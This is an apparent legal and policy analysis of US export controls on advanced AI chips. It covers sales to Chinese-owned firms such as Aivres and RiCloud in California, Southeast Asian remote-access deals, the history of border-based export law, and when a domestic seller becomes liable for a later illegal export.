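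Aivres's business seems to have changed little. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) reports, citing a New York Times investigation, that the company kept its offices and staff and continued to serve its Chinese parent's global business.

The New York Times published that investigation on 6 September 2026. Its reporters examined thousands of shipping records, contracts and corporate documents, and interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials, executives and analysts. According to Asia Times, they found that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including more than $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The machines ultimately served Chinese customers, including Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

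IANS describes the whole $5.6 billion as AI chips that went from the United States to China. This goes beyond the findings as Asia Times reports them, on both the amount and the destination. The Blackwell machines account for somewhat more than half of the total, and a Chinese customer such as ByteDance can use a server in Malaysia over a network without receiving any hardware.

Two deals show how the trade worked. In the smaller one, INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, got access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Aivres supplied the machines to an Indonesian telecoms company, which operated them and rented out the computing power. The machines came in 32 server racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation. INF Tech is not on the Entity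 List.

The Indonesian deal also seems to have led to a false report of smuggling. According to Asia Times, the Journal reported in November 2025 that some Aivres servers had reached Southeast Asia and then been "diverted into China". Tom's Hardware puts the servers in Jakarta in its account of the Journal's investigation of the INF Tech deal. If both are describing the same Journal report, Asia Times has probably confused a Chinese company's use of the chips with their shipment to China.

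The larger deal is for ByteDance. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes a plan for about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 chips, at a cost that could exceed $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, buys the servers from Aivres and provides them for ByteDance's use. This was still a plan when Reuters reported it in March 2026, so it isn't clear how many of these systems The New York Times's total includes.

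In both deals, the company that took delivery was apparently not Chinese. An exporter applying the headquarters test would look at the telecoms company in Jakarta or at Aolani. INF Tech and ByteDance wanted the computing power but did not have to own or receive a chip to use it.

In response to The New York Times's findings, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners, which work with it to ensure that sales comply with export rules. Aivres was still one of those partners in late November 2026. Boswell (2026), in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, reported for CBS News that Aivres was one of two Chinese-owned companies in California buying the chips. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, adds that Nvidia lists Aivres as an "elite" partner, its highest tier.

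### Who owns Aivres?

News reports call Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, but The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held 33 percent of it. That stake is below the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent threshold.

Both descriptions can be right, because they refer to different dates. Inspur's interim report showed that the group fully owned Aivres in August 2023. A financial columnist on the Chinese website Eastmoney, whom Asia Times quotes, says Aivres later became a sister company of its former owner. The Journal's figure is more than two years newer than the interim report. The evidence best supports the conclusion that Inspur once owned all of Aivres and held about a third of it by late 2025. The later articles that call Aivres a "subsidiary" don't give a percentage that would contradict this.

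It is less clear who holds the other two thirds. Some Chinese commentators say that China Greatwall Technology Group, which China's central government owns, now controls Aivres entirely. Asia Times found that they cited no official announcement, so this is still a rumour.

| Owner of Aivres | Do listed parties own at least 50 percent? | Is its ultimate parent Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspur owns all of it, as in 2023 | Yes, if a listed Inspur company holds the shares | Yes |
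| Inspur owns 33 percent, as The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 | No, unless other listed parties own at least another 17 percent | Unclear, because it depends on who controls the rest |
| China Greatwall owns all of it, as commentators claim | Apparently no, since China Greatwall is not on the Entity List | Yes |

None of these answers affects Aivres's purchases in California. Aivres is a US person whoever owns it, so the Affiliates Rule probably does not cover it at any ownership percentage. The headquarters test covers only destinations outside the United States.

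Ownership could matter a great deal if Aivres wanted its own data centre abroad. Suppose it formed a subsidiary in Singapore and shipped Blackwell servers there. If Inspur owned all of Aivres, the subsidiary would have a Chinese ultimate parent, and the shipment would need a licence under the headquarters test. The Affiliates Rule would cover the subsidiary too, if the rule were in force and a listed Inspur company held the shares. If Inspur owned only a third and nobody else in China controlled Aivres, the subsidiary might count as part of an American group, and might even qualify for the exclusion that lets exporters send chips to US-headquartered companies in Singapore without a licence.

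Ownership is easier to establish at RiCloud AI, the other company in the CBS report. RiCloud is a data-centre company in San Jose, and its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. A RiCloud office in Tokyo would clearly fail the headquarters test. But Nvidia classifies its sales to RiCloud in San Jose as domestic in its public filings, and the export rules treat them the same way.

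According to Faisal, RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. In 2026 it signed a $120 million agreement to lease 300 Nvidia servers to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. A careful supplier would ask questions about such a customer, though having an odd customer is not in itself a violation.

### Was the Aivres trade lawful?

Aivres's purchases inside the United States did not require a licence, and no public evidence shows that the purchases broke the law. The Eastmoney columnist describes Aivres as "legally purchasing" the chips "as a US entity", which is consistent with the regulations. The purchases could still be unlawful if a seller or Aivres knew that an illegal export would follow.

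The exports are more complicated because the rules changed during the period in which they took place. In April 2024, when The New York Times's count begins, a company needed no licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Indonesia unless the headquarters test applied to the recipient. Shipments to companies like Aolani at that time were probably lawful, unless Aivres knew that the chips would be sent on to China or put to some other forbidden use.

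From 15 May 2025, the exports also came under the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which the Commerce Department had said it would not enforce. A good part of the $3 billion probably falls in this period, because Blackwell machines only began to ship in large numbers around the start of 2025. On a strict reading, these exports needed licences. But lawyers told The Wall Street Journal that the Indonesian arrangement complied with current rules, according to PC Gamer. The government would also find it hard to punish a company for relying on the department's announcement.

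A former assistant secretary of commerce told the Journal that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the government examine the customers in such deals as well as the exporter. Without the rule, the government was leaving companies to "do their own due diligence".

The main dispute is whether Aivres was buying for itself or for Inspur. An American company may buy and export chips on its own behalf, but if Inspur was the real purchaser or end user of an exported server, the shipment needed a licence because Inspur is on the Entity List. IANS reports the general rule that nobody may buy restricted American technology for a blacklisted company, and says Aivres "appears to be taking advantage of several loopholes".

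The shared history, offices and staff make it plausible that Aivres was working for Inspur, but they don't prove that Inspur was a party to any particular shipment. Prosecutors would need something more specific, such as a contract in Inspur's name, or evidence that Inspur paid for the servers or secretly controlled a data centre.

Four officials told The New York Times anonymously that federal officials had begun to look into Aivres's business, but did not make clear how far the inquiry had got. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that the US government had not accused Aivres or RiCloud of wrongdoing.

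By then, new rules had restricted the trade without any action against Aivres itself. Since 19 November 2026, Aivres has needed a licence to send Blackwell servers to companies like Aolani in Malaysia or the telecoms operator in Jakarta. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

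## Why does the law stop at the border, and do other US laws go further?

US export controls stop at the border because Congress has built them around exports since the 1940s. In 1985 Congress gave the government power over some sales inside the country, but it removed that power when it passed ECRA in 2018. Other laws go further. Sanctions can stop an American seller from dealing with a foreign-owned company in California, and the Defense Production Act lets the President decide who gets scarce goods. There is no public record of any administration using either law to keep AI chips from a Chinese-owned company in the United States. BIS probably can't require licences for such sales under ECRA as written, though it could probably make sellers report them.

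### From scarce materials to military technology

In early 1949 Congress was worried about shortages as well as military threats. In the *Export Control Act of 1949*, it found first that certain materials were still in short supply at home and abroad, and second that unrestricted exports of goods with military significance might affect national security. The act's first stated aim was to protect the economy from "the excessive drain of scarce materials".

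A border control suits that aim because if a mill in Ohio sells steel to a factory in Michigan, the country still has the steel, whoever owns the factory. The act let the President "prohibit or curtail the exportation from the United States" of any goods or technical data. The rules applied only if there was an export, but they could cover anyone who financed, transported or serviced it, so a bank in Chicago could come under them without sending anything abroad itself.

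Thirty years later the priorities had changed. The first aim of the *Export Administration Act of 1979* was to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's "military potential" and so harm US security. Addressing shortages came third. Congress also found that export restrictions could damage employment and the balance of payments. It told the government to use controls "only to the extent necessary", and under the heading "Right of export" it barred officials from requiring permission to export except to carry out the act's stated policies.

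The 1979 act kept the border as the dividing line. This made sense for the goods of the time, since a machine tool in Ohio could not make parts for a Soviet factory without someone shipping the tool or the parts. It also matched the constitutional power that Congress was delegating, which the Congressional Research Service, in *The Export Administration Act*, describes as the power "to regulate foreign commerce". But Congress can also regulate commerce between the states, so the Constitution would have let it require a licence for a sale from California to Nevada.

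### When Congress did cover domestic sales

By 1983 some senators thought the controls should not stop at the border. In *The Export Administration Act Amendments of 1983*, the Senate Banking Committee warned that Soviet-bloc governments were using embassies and front companies in the United States to get around them. Its main example was Polamco, a company owned by the Polish government but incorporated in Delaware and Illinois. One of its officials spent several years collecting information on US defence systems through an employee of an American contractor. Both men went to prison, but Polamco stayed in business.

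The committee also saw that a foreign government might gain know-how without taking anything home, if its agents bought sensitive technology and studied it in the United States.

Congress addressed this in the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*, which let the government prohibit or limit transfers of goods and technology "within the United States to embassies and affiliates of controlled countries". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2014) section records that the act also changed the meaning of "export" to include a transfer inside the country to such an embassy or affiliate. The term also covered a transfer to anyone, inside or outside the country, if the person making it knew or intended that the goods would go on to an unauthorised recipient.

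In 1988 Congress made clear that affiliates included commercial companies "controlled in fact by controlled countries" as well as government offices, according to the U.S. Code's *National security controls* (2015). So for a time, US law allowed the government to require a licence for a sale between two companies in California if a controlled country's government controlled the buyer.

China may have been such a country. A summary of the 1985 law in the Reagan Library includes China on the underlying list, alongside the Warsaw Pact countries. But the President could remove countries from the list, and the 1988 amendments mention China separately from "a controlled country", which suggests its status had changed by then.

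If the rumour that the state-owned China Greatwall controls Aivres is true, Aivres is the kind of company that Congress had in mind for the old power. Foreign ownership alone was never enough for the power to apply, so it would cover RiCloud AI only if the Chinese government actually controlled it.

Commerce seems to have made little use of the power for ordinary goods. The export lawyer John McKenzie, in *The Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*, warned clients at the time that several parts of the act would have no effect until the department wrote rules for them. The clearest trace of the power in today's regulations is the encryption software rule, which mentions embassies and affiliates.

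The 1979 act was temporary, and Congress repeatedly let it lapse. Each time, presidents kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. They did so in 1984 and 1985, and again from 2001 until Congress passed ECRA. IEEPA can cover dealings inside the country, but BIS kept defining the export of goods as sending them abroad, so in those years it was partly BIS's choice that the controls stopped at the border.

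ECRA repealed nearly all of the 1979 act, including the provision on embassies and affiliates, and Congress put nothing similar in its place.

### Do the reasons hold for AI chips?

The burden on trade is the reason with the best support in official sources. ECRA's *Statement of policy*, in the U.S. Code, repeats the 1979 instruction to use controls only as far as necessary and only after considering their effect on the economy. Both laws addressed the burden on exporters, so applying the argument to domestic sales is a later reconstruction, but a sensible one. If every sale of an advanced AI chip needed a licence, BIS would have to approve every American cloud company's purchases of these chips, and delays at BIS could hold up data centres across the country.

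The argument is weaker against a licence requirement that applied only to buyers with a Chinese ultimate parent. Sellers would still have to ask every customer who owns it, at some cost, but exporters of advanced chips already have to ask this under the headquarters test.

Lawmakers also considered how the controls would be enforced. The Senate Banking Committee wanted the Customs Service to enforce them partly because Customs already had staff at the major points of exit. The committee's bill would have confirmed that customs officers could search outgoing shipments on the same basis as incoming ones. Two federal appeals courts had already approved such searches, but the standard was unclear elsewhere. The government can check goods at a few known places along the border, under search powers it doesn't have in an ordinary warehouse.

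This is an advantage for AI chips, but an inspector may have to spot a falsely labeled H200 server among thousands of legitimate computers. If the inspector misses it, the next chance to find it is in another country.

Another argument for stopping at the border is that American courts can still reach goods inside the country. This argument does not appear in the statutes, and it conflicts with the committee's discussion of embassies, which treats a purchase inside the United States as a danger in itself. It still has some force, because while a server is in Virginia, investigators can get a warrant to seize it and a subpoena for its owner's records, neither of which they could easily do in Shenzhen. But they have to know where the server is, and the export rules don't require a domestic buyer to tell them. A small company may also have few assets to seize once the servers are gone.

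The buyer's legal status is a weaker reason. The 1979 act counted even the permanent American branch of a foreign company as a US person, and ECRA also treats a company incorporated in the United States as American. In *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano* (1982), the Supreme Court similarly held that a Japanese company's New York subsidiary was an American company under a trade treaty. These rules explain how the law classifies a subsidiary, but not why an export control should ignore its owner. Polamco was an American company too, and Congress changed the law because of companies like it. BIS already looks beyond where a subsidiary is incorporated when the subsidiary is in Malaysia.

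Treaties are probably the weakest reason, and they appear to be another after-the-fact explanation. World trade rules forbid most restrictions on exports, so the United States has to defend its existing chip controls, which China challenged at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, under a national security exception. A domestic rule against Chinese-owned buyers could raise a different complaint, because the United States has promised to treat foreign-owned suppliers of many services no worse than its own. The United States would presumably invoke the security exception again.

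Older treaties with countries such as Japan and Germany promise fair treatment to companies in the United States that those countries' nationals own. These treaties could be an obstacle to a licence requirement covering all foreign-owned buyers, but much less so to a rule aimed at Chinese ownership, because the United States has no equivalent treaty with China.

### Laws that cover dealings inside the country

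Several federal laws apply to transactions even when nothing leaves the United States. They apply under different conditions, and most were not written to keep American goods from a particular buyer.

| Law | What triggers it | Could it cover a chip sale to a Chinese-owned US company? | Any public record of such use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA sanctions | A declared emergency and a foreign interest in property | Yes, if the government imposed suitable sanctions | Not for AI chips, though sanctions have covered foreign-owned US companies |
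| Arms-export rules | A defence article on the US Munitions List | Generally no | No |
| Technology-transaction rules | Technology from a supplier with ties to a foreign adversary | Not when the Chinese-owned company is only the buyer | No |
| Foreign-investment review | A foreign investment in a US business or certain land | Only through conditions on the investment | No |
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Possibly, if chips were scarce enough | No |

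IEEPA, the sanctions law, has the widest scope. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has any interest, even if the property is in the United States. The law's exceptions, such as those for personal communications and donations of food and medicine, would not cover an ordinary chip sale.

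The Treasury Department treats a company as blocked if blocked parties own at least half of it, even if it is American. When Treasury sanctioned Venezuela's state oil company in January 2019, the sanctions also covered CITGO, its refining subsidiary in Houston. Treasury had to issue a general licence so that other American companies could keep doing business with CITGO.

The same method could stop a chip sale. If Treasury blocked Inspur, and Inspur owned half of Aivres, Nvidia would need Treasury's permission to sell Aivres a server in San Jose. The Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur's stake was 33 percent. That stake alone would not be enough, but Treasury could also block Aivres directly.

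Blocking is drastic because it freezes a company's assets and cuts it off from its bank, landlord and suppliers. The President could instead use IEEPA to prohibit only sales of advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents. That would come close to a domestic version of the headquarters test and would not need a new statute.

**Arms exports.** The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military items. They treat handing a defence article to a foreign embassy in the United States as an export, and also an American's transfer of ownership of certain aircraft, vessels or satellites to a foreign person (Export Compliance Training Institute, *When Is an Export Not an Export?*, 2021).

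The ITAR are even stricter for some countries. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) barred sales of defence articles to listed countries, "including the embassies or consulates" of those countries. China was on the list then and still is.

These rules don't apply to advanced AI chips, which are on Commerce's list and not the State Department's. Even if the government moved the chips to the State Department's list, the embassy rule would probably not cover the typical buyer. A company incorporated in California isn't an embassy, and the ITAR treat it as American. Congress and the State Department have treated some transfers inside the United States to foreign governments and foreign persons as exports, but not transfers to foreign companies' American subsidiaries.

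**Technology transactions.** Commerce also has powers over information and communications technology and services (ICTS). President Trump created them by executive order in May 2019, using IEEPA. They let Commerce prohibit the purchase, installation or use of technology from a supplier owned, controlled or directed by a foreign adversary, if it poses an unacceptable risk. BIS runs the programme.

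Unlike the Entity List, the programme takes ownership into account, so an American company under Chinese control can count as a supplier with ties to a foreign adversary. Commerce has already used the powers inside the country. In June 2024 it banned the American subsidiary of Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software to US customers, and in January 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars.

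But the programme is meant to protect American users from foreign technology, whereas the chip controls limit foreign access to American technology. When Nvidia sells a server to Aivres, the programme's rules do not apply, because nothing about Nvidia as the supplier triggers them. If Aivres then sold the server to a hospital in Ohio, Commerce might be able to intervene, provided that a foreign adversary controlled Aivres and the sale created a serious enough risk.

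The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses, some smaller investments in sensitive companies and some purchases of land near military sites. It does not review purchases of servers. It also generally does not review a foreign company that starts a new American business, so a Chinese group can usually incorporate a data-centre company in California without CFIUS approval.

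CFIUS has more influence when a Chinese investor buys an existing data centre. It can attach conditions to its approval, which could include limits on what chips the business buys or who uses them. In May 2024 President Biden, on the committee's advice, ordered the Chinese-owned company MineOne to sell the land where it was mining cryptocurrency, beside a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, and to remove its equipment. The government acted because the specialised computers there were near the base and might be used to spy on it. It would have had no such power over the same computers in an ordinary industrial park.

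The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President allocate materials for national defence and require companies to fill defence orders first. These powers apply regardless of the buyer's nationality. In principle, the President could direct Nvidia to supply the Pentagon and American laboratories before anyone else, which might leave few chips for a Chinese-owned buyer.

However, the President can control the general civilian distribution of a product only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. That is an awkward basis for refusing a particular customer. A chip shortage might justify sending more chips to the military, but it would not obviously justify barring only Chinese-owned companies from buying the rest.

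The act is more useful for gathering information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under it requiring reports from companies that were developing very powerful AI models or acquiring large computing clusters. These companies had to report whether or not they exported anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the power to demand information comes from the act, so revoking the order did not remove it.

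### Could BIS require a licence for a domestic sale?

BIS has not ruled out controlling sales to foreign-owned companies inside the United States. In the introduction to Part 734 of the EAR, BIS explains that the part shows how far the agency has used its legal authority and does not define the limits of that authority. The current definition of "export" is therefore BIS's own rule, which it could amend within the limits set by ECRA.

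The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* requires the government to control "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items". ECRA defines reexports and in-country transfers as taking place abroad, so to control a sale in California, BIS would have to argue that it is an export.

BIS could argue that ECRA's definition of "export" covers more than shipments abroad and releases of technology or source code, because it introduces them with the word "includes", which often signals examples rather than a complete list. ECRA also directs the President to protect American technology by prohibiting unauthorised transfers to foreign persons "in the United States or outside the United States". BIS could also cite its rule on spacecraft sales, which neither part of ECRA's definition mentions.

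The case against is stronger. Congress considered transfers inside the country when it wrote the definition, and it included only technology and source code. Congress would have had little reason to write a separate provision for these two if "export" covered handing any controlled item to a foreign-owned company. Congress also knew how to authorise controls on domestic sales of goods, having done so explicitly in 1985, and it repealed that wording in the same law that contains the new definition.

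Even ECRA's language on transfers inside the country refers to foreign persons, and the typical buyer, a subsidiary incorporated in a state such as California, is not one. To cover these sales, BIS would have to stretch the meaning of "export" to include both goods that stay in the country and sales from one American company to another. The spacecraft rule is a weak precedent for this because it applies to foreign nationals and BIS wrote it in 2016, before ECRA.

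A court would probably reject such a rule. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable. But the rule could be hard to bring before a judge, because ECRA exempts BIS from the usual procedure for challenging federal rules, as the 1949 act largely did. A seller might have to argue that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, or break the rule and raise the point as a defence, and many companies would comply instead.

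A narrower power in ECRA could cover sales to military buyers. It lets the government control the activities of US persons, "wherever located", that relate to certain weapons or to foreign military, security or intelligence services. The U.S. Code also requires licences for some supporting activities, and this power doesn't depend on an export. BIS could plausibly require a licence before a distributor in San Jose sold servers to a local company that was buying for the Chinese army. It could not use the same power to cover every company with a parent in Shenzhen, most of which have ordinary commercial customers.

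The government would therefore need either a new statute or an order under IEEPA to impose a general licence requirement. A statute would be more secure, because an IEEPA order depends on a declared emergency that the President must renew each year, and a later President could end it at any time.

The law has treated reporting and record-keeping differently from licensing since the beginning. The 1949 act limited the licensing power to exports, but a separate section let officials demand reports and records from "any person" when this was necessary or appropriate to enforce the act. ECRA keeps the distinction. It lets Commerce obtain information from US persons as needed to carry out the law, and it lists "requirements for compliance" among the means of enforcement.

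BIS could therefore probably require distributors to record each domestic sale of advanced AI chips and report the buyer's ultimate parent, the number of chips and the address where the buyer plans to install them. The link to exports is easy to show, because a buyer in Los Angeles may export the chips the next day, and investigators can't check whether servers have left the country if they don't know who bought them. The rule would also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which applies when an agency asks the public for information.

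Under such a rule, the sale could go ahead even if BIS disapproved of the buyer. If BIS also made the seller wait for an answer before delivering the chips, the report would start to work as a licence application, and the rule would face the same objections as a licence requirement.

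## When does a domestic sale break the law?

A domestic sale of AI chips breaks US law if the seller knows that someone intends to export them illegally. The seller can be liable even if it ships nothing abroad itself and customs officers stop the chips at the port. Carelessness alone is generally not enough, because the main rules that apply to domestic sellers require knowledge. But knowledge includes awareness that an illegal export is highly probable, and a seller cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts.

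### Selling with knowledge of a violation

General Prohibition Ten is the export rule that limits domestic sales most directly. In BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, it bars anyone from selling, financing, storing, transporting or servicing an item "to be exported" if they know that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. To penalise a domestic seller, BIS has to prove four things:

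- The chips were subject to the EAR, as all chips in the United States are.
- Someone was going to export them.
- The export would break the rules, or someone intended a violation.
- The seller knew this when it made the sale.

Section 764.2(e), in BIS's *Part 764*, is nearly identical but also covers any item "otherwise subject to the EAR", a phrase that also appears in ECRA. The added phrase rarely matters, because a plan to smuggle a server is also a plan to export it. It could matter if the buyer's plan collapsed and the seller argued that the server was never "to be exported". Under section 764.2(e), BIS would only have to show that someone had intended a violation and that the seller knew.

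Both provisions apply only if somebody breaks the rules. If the buyer's export needs no licence, the seller can lawfully make the sale even if it knows about the export. In April 2024, a distributor in San Jose could generally sell servers to a company that it knew would ship them to a Malaysian-owned data centre. Since 19 November 2026 that export has needed a licence, so the distributor would break the law if it sold the servers knowing that the buyer didn't have one. The domestic seller's legal risk therefore grows whenever BIS requires licences for another destination or forbids another use, even if the rules on domestic sales stay the same.

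The seller's obligations continue after delivery. If the distributor learns that a server has reached Shenzhen illegally, it cannot legally repair the machine or send spare parts. But it generally does not have to tell the government. BIS invites people to report violations but does not list these reports among its mandatory ones. A distributor that turns away a suspicious buyer can also choose not to report it, and the buyer can try another distributor.

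BIS has used section 764.2(e) against sellers. GW Thompson Law describes a settlement with a company called Unisol, which BIS accused of having "sold or transferred for export" thermal cameras to Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without licences. But Unisol exported the cameras itself, so the case shows little about how BIS would treat a seller whose customer did the exporting.

### What counts as knowledge

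BIS defines knowledge to include certainty, near certainty, and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts. The definition also covers "reason to know", so under the EAR that phrase depends on what the particular seller was aware of. In other areas of law, it often means what a reasonable person would have realised.

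NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, sums up the test as "What did you really think was happening?" The high-probability wording has been in the EAR since 1996 and also appears in the US law against bribing foreign officials. BIS proposed changing the definition in 2004, but the old wording is still in force.

BIS has not attached a percentage to "high probability", so its meaning is open to argument. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *How Export Regulations Impact Domestic Activities* (2023) warns that a domestic sale could be a violation if the seller knows "or suspects" that the buyer will send the goods to China without a required licence. This is sensible advice, but it goes beyond the definition. A distributor that finds a customer slightly odd does not yet know of a violation, though it may have to ask more questions.

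BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, even if its managers are unaware, so a remark to a junior salesperson may be enough to establish that the company knew.

### Strict liability, knowledge and wilfulness

An exporter can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know it was doing anything wrong. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* lets Commerce impose civil penalties for violations of the export rules and does not mention intent. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted such strict liability under the earlier export statute. If a clerk mislabels a crate and an H200 server goes to Shenzhen without a licence, the exporter has committed a violation, although BIS can consider the honest mistake when it sets the penalty.

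A domestic seller usually doesn't face strict liability, because the sale becomes a violation only if the seller has knowledge. One possible exception is Section 764.2(b), which forbids anyone to "cause" or "permit" a violation and does not mention knowledge. BIS could try to use it against an innocent distributor whose customer smuggled the chips. But if the customer lied about its plans and arranged the export itself, it would be hard to argue that the distributor caused the violation.

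To convict someone of a crime under ECRA, prosecutors must prove that the person acted "willfully". In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court explained that acting willfully generally means a person knows their conduct is unlawful. The person doesn't have to know which rule the conduct breaks.

Suppose a salesperson knows that a buyer will send servers to Shenzhen without a licence, but honestly believes that no licence is necessary. That mistake would be a strong defence to a criminal charge under ECRA, but a weaker one in a civil case, where BIS could argue that the salesperson knew all the facts that made the export illegal. BIS would also only have to show that a violation was more likely than not, while prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Morrison Foerster notes that civil and criminal investigations often run in parallel.

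### Smuggling, conspiracy and lies

Prosecutors can also use criminal laws outside the export statute. The U.S. Code's *Smuggling goods from the United States* applies to anyone who exports goods illegally, or who receives, conceals, buys or sells such goods "prior to exportation", knowing that the planned export is illegal. A distributor and its customer could both commit this crime in California before the goods reach a port.

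The smuggling statute requires knowledge but does not use the word "willfully". In practice this differs little from ECRA, because the seller still has to know that the export would be illegal. Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge here too. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court drew on criminal law to hold that this requires both believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

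Prosecutors often use the statute, which covers every kind of merchandise. TRAC's *Smuggling goods from the United States*, based on federal enforcement records, counts 180 prosecutions and 140 convictions for all goods in fiscal year 2026 up to March. The figures don't show how many cases involved chips or domestic sellers.

A seller does not join a conspiracy just by knowing what the buyer plans to do. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court affirmed an appeals court's reversal of the convictions of merchants who had sold sugar and other supplies to illegal distillers. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold morphine to a doctor by mail. The Court reasoned that morphine was a restricted product and that the company had encouraged unusually large orders over several years.

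An AI server falls somewhere between sugar and morphine, since anyone can generally buy one in the United States but its export is tightly restricted. A single sale might not prove that a distributor had joined its customer's scheme. Repeated large orders, special packaging or an inflated price would be much better evidence. Even without a conspiracy, a distributor that sells a server knowing it is intended for illegal export can break General Prohibition Ten and the smuggling statute.

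Export law prohibits making false statements to the government, either directly or "indirectly through any other person". If a buyer lies to a distributor and the distributor repeats the lie in an export filing, the buyer may be responsible for the false filing. An exporter that enters the code "NLR", for "no license required", on the form certifies that the shipment does not need a licence, which is a false statement if the shipment does need one.

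A purely domestic sale may involve no export filing, so a lie to the seller may never reach the government. Prosecutors can then consider wire fraud, which covers lies told by phone or email to obtain someone's property. Smugglers often pay full price, but under *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) prosecutors don't have to prove that the buyer meant to cause the seller a financial loss.

| Offence | What the government must prove | Maximum penalty for an individual |
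|---|---|---|
| Breach of General Prohibition Ten or section 764.2(e), civil | A sale of controlled goods; a past, imminent or intended violation; the seller's knowledge of it | A fine of twice the transaction's value, or a fixed sum if that is higher |
| Crime under ECRA | A violation of the export rules; wilfulness | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Attempt under ECRA | A wilful attempt, including a substantial step towards the violation | 20 years and $1 million |
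| Smuggling, by a buyer or seller | A purchase or sale before export; a planned illegal export; knowledge that it would be illegal | 10 years and a fine |
| Conspiracy under general federal law | An agreement to commit a crime; intent to take part; an act by one member to advance it | 5 years and a fine; 20 years and $1 million if charged under ECRA |
| False statement to a federal agency | A false statement about something important; knowledge that it was false; wilfulness | 5 years and a fine |
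| False export filing | False information in the filing; knowledge that it was false | 5 years and a $10,000 fine |
| Wire fraud | A scheme to obtain property by an important lie; intent to defraud; use of phone, email or similar means | 20 years and a fine |

ECRA sets the fixed civil maximum at $300,000 per violation, and the government raises it for inflation. It was $308,901 in 2021–22, according to Stony Brook University's *Who Can Be Penalized?*, and $374,474 in 2025. The fixed amount hardly matters for large server orders, because the penalty can instead be as high as twice the value of the sale, which is much more.

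Other consequences may hurt a company more than the fine. A court can order a company convicted under ECRA to forfeit its gross proceeds from the violation, with no deduction for what it paid for the servers. If a company is convicted of smuggling, conspiracy or false statements, Commerce can bar it from exporting for up to ten years after the conviction. A distributor with only American customers might survive such a ban, but a server maker with customers around the world could lose much of its business.

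### When must a seller ask questions?

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, in Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR, places "no affirmative duty upon exporters to inquire, verify, or otherwise 'go behind'" what the customer has told them, provided there are no red flags and no specific rule requires a check. Some chip rules require checks, including BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, but they don't create a general duty to investigate every domestic buyer.

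The seller should look into any red flag and then reconsider everything it knows. It may go ahead if it finds a good explanation. If it sells without one, BIS may later argue that the seller knew about the violation. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling salespeople not to let customers discuss where the goods are going. It usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor when it decides on a penalty.

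The guidance is written mainly for exporters, but it explicitly covers the ban on proceeding with knowledge of a violation, and that ban also applies to domestic sellers. One of its red flags is a buyer who is evasive about whether a product is for domestic use or export. As a last step, BIS tells sellers who still have concerns to drop the deal or submit the facts, usually in a licence application, and wait. A domestic seller isn't exporting anything, so it has no export licence to apply for. In practice it can turn the customer down or ask BIS for advice.

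The supplement's list had grown to 29 red flags by May 2026. The older ones include a customer with little business background, a freight company as the final destination, and a buyer who refuses routine installation. A newer one is a customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, especially if the supplier used to sell similar goods to the listed company. This flag could apply to a company like Aivres, which kept its staff when it dropped the Inspur name, if its managers also worked for Inspur.

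Two entries on the list currently have little or no effect. BIS has suspended the entry about owners on the Entity List, along with the rest of the Affiliates Rule. The other concerns model weights under a classification that the November 2026 rule removed, as Morrison Foerster explains.

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the government also published BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It adds 11 red flags for chips and data centres, and several explicitly cover domestic customers or customers "wherever located". The most useful ones for a domestic seller are:

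- The customer gives only a home address for an order too large for personal use.
- The customer has little or no presence online.
- The customer's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company, or matches the address of a blacklisted party.
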